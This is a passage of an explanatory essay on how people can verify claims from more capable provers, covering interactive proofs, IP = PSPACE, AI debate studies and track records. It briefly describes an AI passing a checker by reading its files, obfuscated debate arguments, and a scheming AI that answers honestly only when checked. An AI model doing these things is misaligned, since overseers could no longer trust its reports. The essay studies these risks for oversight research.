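In the small example, Arthur might choose G and renumber it to get the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. No point has three lines, so Merlin can tell that K came from G. If the graphs are not isomorphic, Merlin can always answer, given enough computing power. If they are isomorphic, randomly renumbering G is exactly as likely to produce K as randomly renumbering H. K then contains no information about the coin, so even an all-powerful Merlin can only guess.

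A single round therefore catches a false claim half the time. A false claim survives two rounds a quarter of the time and twenty rounds one time in 1,048,576. Arthur only has to toss coins, renumber points and compare Merlin's answers with his own notes.

In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) discuss this protocol as a way to test a mysterious device that supposedly outperforms every known computer. They say that after N correct answers, people can be sure with probability 1 − 2<sup>−N</sup> that the graphs are different. Strictly, that is the probability of catching a false claim. How sure people should be also depends on how many of the claims are false in the first place. But even if only one in a thousand of Merlin's claims were true, about 99.9% of the claims that passed twenty rounds would be true.

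The test fails if Merlin can see the coin. Aaronson points out that the proof is only as good as Arthur's reasons for believing that Merlin isn't spying on him. An AI system that could read the checker's files would pass every round even if its claim was false.

Arthur also learns nothing about why the graphs are different, because Merlin only tells him which graph Arthur started with, which he already knew. Since he knew the answers, he could have written both sides of the conversation himself, so he cannot use a record of it to convince anyone else.

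Merlin can still verify more than Arthur, even if a defender of the argument counts Arthur as having now verified the claim too. Merlin could tell the graphs apart before Arthur asked, and he can do the same for pairs Arthur never asks about. Arthur can confirm the claim only with Merlin's help, which the second step of the argument rules out.

### What the theorem IP = PSPACE adds

The approach behind the graph protocol also works for problems that don't involve graphs. In Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, a man says that he is God and that nobody can beat him at chess when he plays White. A short series of random questions would convince the crowd or expose the man, despite an onlooker's objection that no number of victories could prove his claim because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe.

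The reason is a theorem from 1990, which states that the classes IP and PSPACE are the same. IP is the class of problems for which an efficient checker can question a prover in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a checker can simply read. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) explains that neither NP nor IP limits what the prover knows, and that the difference comes from combining random choices with interaction.

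The main technique is easier to see in a counting problem. Suppose a set of rules concerns 100 yes-or-no choices, and Merlin claims to know how many of the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations satisfy all the rules. Arthur can write yes as 1 and no as 0, then translate the rules into a polynomial p (an expression built from additions and multiplications) that equals 1 for each combination that satisfies them all and 0 for the rest. Merlin is then claiming to know the sum of p over all the combinations.

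Merlin first adds up p over the last 99 choices, leaving the first one, x, open, and sends Arthur the resulting polynomial s(x). Arthur checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the total that Merlin claimed. If that total is false, Merlin must have sent a false polynomial to pass this check. Two different polynomials in which x appears to at most the third power can agree at no more than three values of x. Arthur therefore picks a random number r from an enormous range and asks Merlin to defend the value s(r). If Merlin lied, this value is almost certainly false too, but it is a sum over only 99 choices. After 100 such rounds, there are no choices left to add up, and Arthur can calculate p himself.

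If Arthur does all his arithmetic with remainders after division by a forty-digit prime, and no choice appears in p to more than the third power, a false claim has less than a one in 10<sup>36</sup> chance of surviving. Without help, Arthur would have to check about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations.

The theorem applies only to claims stated precisely enough to turn into a calculation like this. Nobody can do that for the claim that there is milk in the fridge, or that one research proposal is better than another. The theorem also assumes a prover powerful enough to answer, so it shows that people could check an AI system's solutions if it produced them, not that any AI system can. Nor does the theorem extend to every precise question. Leitsch and colleagues explain why a device that solved the halting problem could not always back up its answers with proofs that people could check in a predictable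 time.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks, with a trusted but limited network as the checker and a stronger, untrusted one as the prover.

### Debate about ordinary questions

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that a human has to judge the results of AI work at some point, because many tasks people would like to give to AI have vague or subjective descriptions. AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to make that judgement easier. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right.

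Suppose a 300-page report concludes that a dam is safe. One debater says the flood estimate on page 212 is too low. The other answers that the estimate follows from the rainfall records, and the first replies that the engineers left out the wettest year. The judge then only has to check that year.

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem, summarised in *The Oversight Game* (2025), that an efficient judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. In chess, for example, one debater names White's best move, the other names Black's best reply, and so on, so the judge sees only one game. If White can force a win, the debater who says so can win that game whatever the other does.

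Real debaters don't play perfectly. One problem is obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that the honest debater cannot find. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, having the judge check a random step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the mistake. Researchers have designed newer rules to reduce this problem.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Participants first chose between a true and a false statement, and about half held a false belief about the general topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which spoke three times each in at most 100 words. Others questioned a single adviser, which the researchers had told to argue for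 one of the statements, true or false. The researchers also used AI judges weaker than the debaters.

| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, debate followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

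Debate clearly improved people's answers, but 58% correct is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser, which are small enough that the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% were right after reading it. Among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, three quarters were right.

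Earlier experiments had also given mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped much less when the judge had all the information. So the benefit may have come partly from the quotations rather than from the arguments about them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that advantage. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with the answer. Neither was assigned a position to defend. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with letting the strong model argue for its answer without a critic.

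Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In these pairs, the judge's accuracy, measured with equal weight on recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. For example, a critic might name an input for which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge could then work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated its objections as testimony rather than checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

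Debate therefore works best when it ends in something the judge can check, which is also why the graph protocol works. Each repeat of Arthur's test halves the chance of a mistake, but repeating a debate does not, because an argument that misleads a judge once will often mislead the same judge again.

The final judge can also be an AI. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human and AI judges on claims about COVID-19 on which people had strong prior beliefs. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

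A judge can also reach the right verdict and still form a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters may influence how people interpret true evidence by choosing how to present it. In the dam example, a debater could truthfully call a flood a "once-in-a-century event" or say that it has a 26% chance of happening within thirty years, and a town council might respond differently to each.

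### Trusting a good record

For some claims, nobody can find a useful question to ask or a passage to look up. People then often rely on how well a source has done on claims they could check.

In 1610 Galileo announced that his telescope showed four moons circling Jupiter, which nobody could see with the naked eye. People could check what the telescope showed of distant ships and buildings by waiting for the ships to come closer or walking up to the buildings. Martin Horky, who looked through it in Bologna that April, accepted that it worked on Earth but said that it gave false images of the heavens, because some stars appeared double. His worry was reasonable, since nobody could check Jupiter up close. Other observers later saw the same moons through other telescopes, and astronomers learned to predict their positions.

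Horky's worry applies to any track record. Suppose an AI system judged 300 claims that people later checked, and it was right every time. If its error rate were 1%, it would have had only a 5% chance of getting them all right, so its error rate on claims of that kind is probably lower. To show in the same way that its error rate is below one in a million, people would need to check about three million claims. Dorner and colleagues proved that using a model as a judge can save at most half of that work if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

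Even three million correct answers would be little evidence that an AI is right about a different kind of claim. Leitsch and colleagues point out that a finite set of test questions can prove that their mysterious device makes mistakes, but cannot establish that it is right about infinitely many other cases. The claims that people can check may also be systematically easier than the rest, because they leave clear evidence.

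### Finnveden on questions that are hard to verify

Lukas Finnveden discusses this problem for forecasts in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a personal overview of how AI could help society form accurate beliefs. Models can learn to predict tomorrow's news from many past examples. For events more than a year away, developers would have to wait too long for the answers, so they have to rely on feedback from people, who don't know which of these forecasts deserve high ratings.

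Finnveden proposes using forecasts about the next one to twelve months as a "lab". Researchers would find out which kinds of argument, and which ways for people and AI to work together, lead to accurate forecasts over that period, and then use those methods for longer-term forecasts. He wants people to be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. If researchers only knew that a 100,000-word prompt gave good results, they would have no way to judge whether it should also work for forecasts about the next thirty years.

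The proposal still assumes that what works over six months also works over decades. Finnveden suggests testing this with models trained on nothing from the last three, thirty or even three hundred years. A model trained on nothing written after 1996 could forecast events up to 2026, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. Keeping later information out is hard, because people update old web pages and often don't record when. One research team used only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Thirty-year forecasts from the same starting date also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts, because a single war or invention can make hundreds of them wrong at once.

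Even an accurate forecast can mislead the person who receives it. Pesce retells Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who tested seven oracles by asking them what he was doing on a certain day. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, and the oracle at Delphi got it right. Croesus then asked whether he should attack Persia, and Delphi answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. Croesus had tested whether Delphi's answers were true, but not whether he would understand them.

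Finnveden also proposes a test in which one group of researchers makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and others see whether people who use its advice notice. If the users end up with terrible forecasts, people should assume that a deceptive AI system could also fool them about questions that nobody can check. He also suggests asking people questions about a topic after they have talked to an AI system about related topics. If they do worse than people who haven't, the system may be misleading them even if every sentence it produced was true.

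### Whether experts are easier to trust

People also rely on human experts for claims they cannot check, and an expert's record may not carry over to a new kind of claim either. For example, the doctors who were wrong about ulcers were right about most of their patients' other illnesses.

People have more experience of which abilities go together in humans than in AI systems. A structural engineer who has designed forty sound bridges probably also knows when she isn't qualified to design a tunnel. If AI abilities are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, an AI's success on one kind of claim is weaker evidence about another kind than a person's would be. Developers also replace their models every few months, and an older model's track record may not apply to the new one.

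A more serious problem is that an AI system might answer honestly only when it expects somebody to check. Human experts can do this too. For example, a mechanic might take care with the repairs a customer can see and invent the rest. But training could make the problem worse for AI if developers reward correct answers to questions they can check and merely persuasive answers to the rest. Finnveden worries in particular that a scheming AI system, one that secretly pursues its own aims, might mislead people in rare, high-stakes situations. A long record of good answers to ordinary questions would provide little protection against that.

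In other ways, AI systems are easier to test than human experts. Few experts track how often their predictions are right, and none could answer ten thousand questions in a day. Researchers can ask a model the same question with one fact changed, or control exactly what it has read. They could therefore collect questions that nobody could answer at the time but somebody answered later, such as what causes most stomach ulcers, and put them to a model trained only on older texts. With hundreds of such questions, they could measure how well the model's record on ordinary claims predicted its accuracy on these questions. Finnveden notes that experiments like this are difficult to run on people, who already know much of what happened next.
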